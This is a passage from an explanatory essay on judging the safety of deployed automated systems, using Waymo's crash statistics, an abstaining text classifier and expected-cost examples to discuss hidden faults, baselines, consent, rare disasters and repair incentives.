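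Researchers outside Waymo have reached similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It removed duplicate reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury reduction almost exactly matches Waymo's own figure. However, the reduction in all police-reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, because other companies do not publish their driverless mileage.

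Injuries could also be lower because there were fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), which examined federal reports from every operator of automated driving systems (ADS), found that about 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes that Jang compared with human ones, and in 66% of the human crashes. Leaving out empty cars raises the 28% to 44%, which closes about two-fifths of the gap. Empty cars make the average crash less harmful, but they probably explain little of Waymo's 82% reduction. Waymo points out that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which an airbag went off fell just as much.

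### How an average can hide a dangerous fault

Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end crashes. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of its injury crashes, and other drivers probably caused most of them. In the more serious rear-end crashes that Jang studied, other vehicles hit automated cars from behind about eight times as often as automated cars hit the vehicle in front.

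A rarer problem might not show up in the average at all. If one mile in a thousand passed roadworks, and Waymo's cars were ten times as likely as human drivers to injure someone there, those stretches would produce about 10 injury crashes over 271.3 million miles. If the cars kept their present rate everywhere else, the total would be about 193, and the reduction would still be 81%.

The entries into closed freeway lanes were even less likely to appear in these figures, because the comparison covers only surface streets. Waymo also said the entries in its November recall caused no collisions. In *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, Yarin and Anand (2026), who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, argue more broadly that a ride can go badly wrong without the car hitting anything.

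The average also combines many versions of the software. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT, warns that Waymo's current cars may differ from those that drove many of the miles. Waymo combines the versions because dividing the data would make the results less certain. That is reasonable for measuring its overall effect on safety, but a fault introduced by a recent update would hardly change an average taken over years.

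The 82% figure is compatible with California's freeway ban because Waymo can be much safer than human drivers on city streets and still have a dangerous fault on freeways. To decide whether to allow Waymo's cars on freeways, a regulator needs to know how often human drivers enter closed lanes and how much harm Waymo's cars do when they take city streets instead.

### Which human driver?

Waymo's benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. This is the right comparison for estimating how replacing today's traffic with Waymo's cars would affect injuries. But a sober, careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi would want one with careful drivers. Waymo uses an attentive, unimpaired driver as the standard in some of its collision-avoidance research, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

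Without driverless cars, some passengers would call a human driver through an app. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used human Uber driving in San Francisco as a baseline, but had data from only about a million driverless Waymo miles. Waymo argues that the public data are still not enough to compare its cars with taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of crash types.

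In one case, a stricter baseline made little difference. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims over 25 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models with modern safety features.

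Reimer thinks companies that expand should have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers. Waymo argues against waiting for perfection, citing a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The study modeled deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers and waiting years for much safer ones, and found that deploying earlier could prevent more harm. This is a good argument against withholding all driverless cars until they are nearly perfect. It is a weaker argument for any particular use of them, since a company can deploy its cars in cities while keeping them off freeways until it has fixed a known fault.

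### A text classifier that can defer

Evaluations of systems that abstain rarely give everything needed for such a comparison. In *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026), Chandrasekaran describes a small language model that reads a text and replies "yes", "no" or "TBD" (to be decided). A business could use the model to approve requests, block them or send them for review. Its training examples included texts labeled "TBD" because they didn't contain enough evidence for a decision.

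On 44,597 test cases, the model chose the right label 82.6% of the time, which leaves about 7,760 mistakes. Their total cost would be about 7,760 if every mistake were a needless review at a cost of 1, and about 776,000 if every mistake were a wrong approval at a cost of 100. The actual total is somewhere between the two and can't be narrowed down from accuracy alone. Chandrasekaran notes that acting on an unclear case can be worse than sending a clear one for review, but leaves each user to assign the costs. The evaluation materials include counts of each kind of mistake, which a user could multiply by those costs.

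The model did slightly worse on "TBD" (F1 of 0.80) than on "yes" (0.83) or "no" (0.85). F1 is a score out of 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

Montreuil and colleagues' method for choosing an expert and buying information does account for costs. They tested it on FEVER, a set of factual claims to check against evidence, and added the fees for experts and information to the loss from wrong answers. With full training data, their method had the lowest average total at every fee they tried.

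They also found that other training methods can choose the wrong expert. Suppose one expert's answers cost 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, while a second expert's answers cost 0.20 either way. The first expert is better because it can be used without the information, at a cost of 0.10. But a method that combines each expert's costs with and without the information can choose the second. A regulator would make a similar mistake by rejecting a system because of its worst use when a much safer use was available.

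Neither study measures how well people would do the same job without the system. The experiment on clinicians in the previous section included that baseline.

### Who bears the harm, and who agreed to it

Adding up losses treats a hundred small losses as equal to one loss a hundred times larger. If using the freeway spares a thousand passengers a detour that counts as a loss of 1 each, but causes a road worker an injury that counts as 900, then using the freeway has the smaller total loss. That total includes the injury in full, but counting it doesn't resolve the earlier objection that the worker never agreed to the risk.

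That objection is weaker if human drivers would put the same worker in more danger, and strongest when a system protects most people but creates a new danger for a few. Waymo's record is somewhat reassuring, since injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. But the record has no separate category for road workers, and crash figures don't include a patient whose ambulance is stuck behind a stalled car.

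Consent is easier to get when a chatbot's answers affect only its user. But the user has to know roughly how often the chatbot is wrong and have some other way to get an answer.

### Disasters too rare to appear in a test

An expected-cost calculation can include a disaster as its cost times its probability, but that probability may be impossible to estimate. In the opening example, suppose each undetected failure also has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs 10 million. This adds an average of 100 to the cost of each failure, doubling it. Escalation then costs 13,200 and the chatbot's abstention costs 10,640. If the people who now do the work cause no such disasters and *a* is 1, withholding still costs 10,000, which makes it the cheapest response.

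A trial of 10,000 cases would almost certainly miss this, because with 50 undetected failures the chance of seeing a disaster is about 0.05%. The developer would need about 14 million cases for a 50% chance of seeing one. Until then, escalation would appear from the records to cost 8,200 and to be clearly better than withholding.

Even with accurate probabilities, some people would pay more than the expected cost to avoid a disaster that nobody could recover from. A company that loses 8,200 on every batch of cases can plan for it. A 1% chance of losing 820,000 has the same expected cost but could put the company out of business.

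### Whether deployment reduces the pressure to repair

The calculation also treats the system as fixed. A good fallback reduces harm but gives the company that develops the system less reason to repair it, which may delay the repair. Suppose a repair costs 100,000 and would prevent all 500 failures. If the system acts on every case and the company pays for the harm, the company recovers the cost of the repair after two batches of 10,000 cases. With escalation, undetected failures and handovers together cost only 8,200 per batch, so recovery takes about 12 batches. If other people bear the cost of the undetected failures, the company pays only 3,200 per batch for handovers, and recovery takes about 31 batches.

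A delayed repair can outweigh the immediate saving from deployment. Suppose a company that can't sell its system would finish repairing it in the time five batches take. With *a* at 1, people would bear a cost of 50,000 while they waited. Deploying the system with escalation costs 8,200 per batch, so deployment is worse if the repair then takes longer than about six batches. If the repair still takes five, deployment saves 9,000.

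Deployment can also lead to earlier repair, because it provides money and examples of failures. Waymo's experience doesn't settle which effect is stronger, because its cars entered closed lanes again after both updates. They were off the freeways after the June update but still driving on them after the November one. A regulator can add to the company's own incentives to make repairs. Under California's ban, Waymo loses freeway business until it can show that its repair works.
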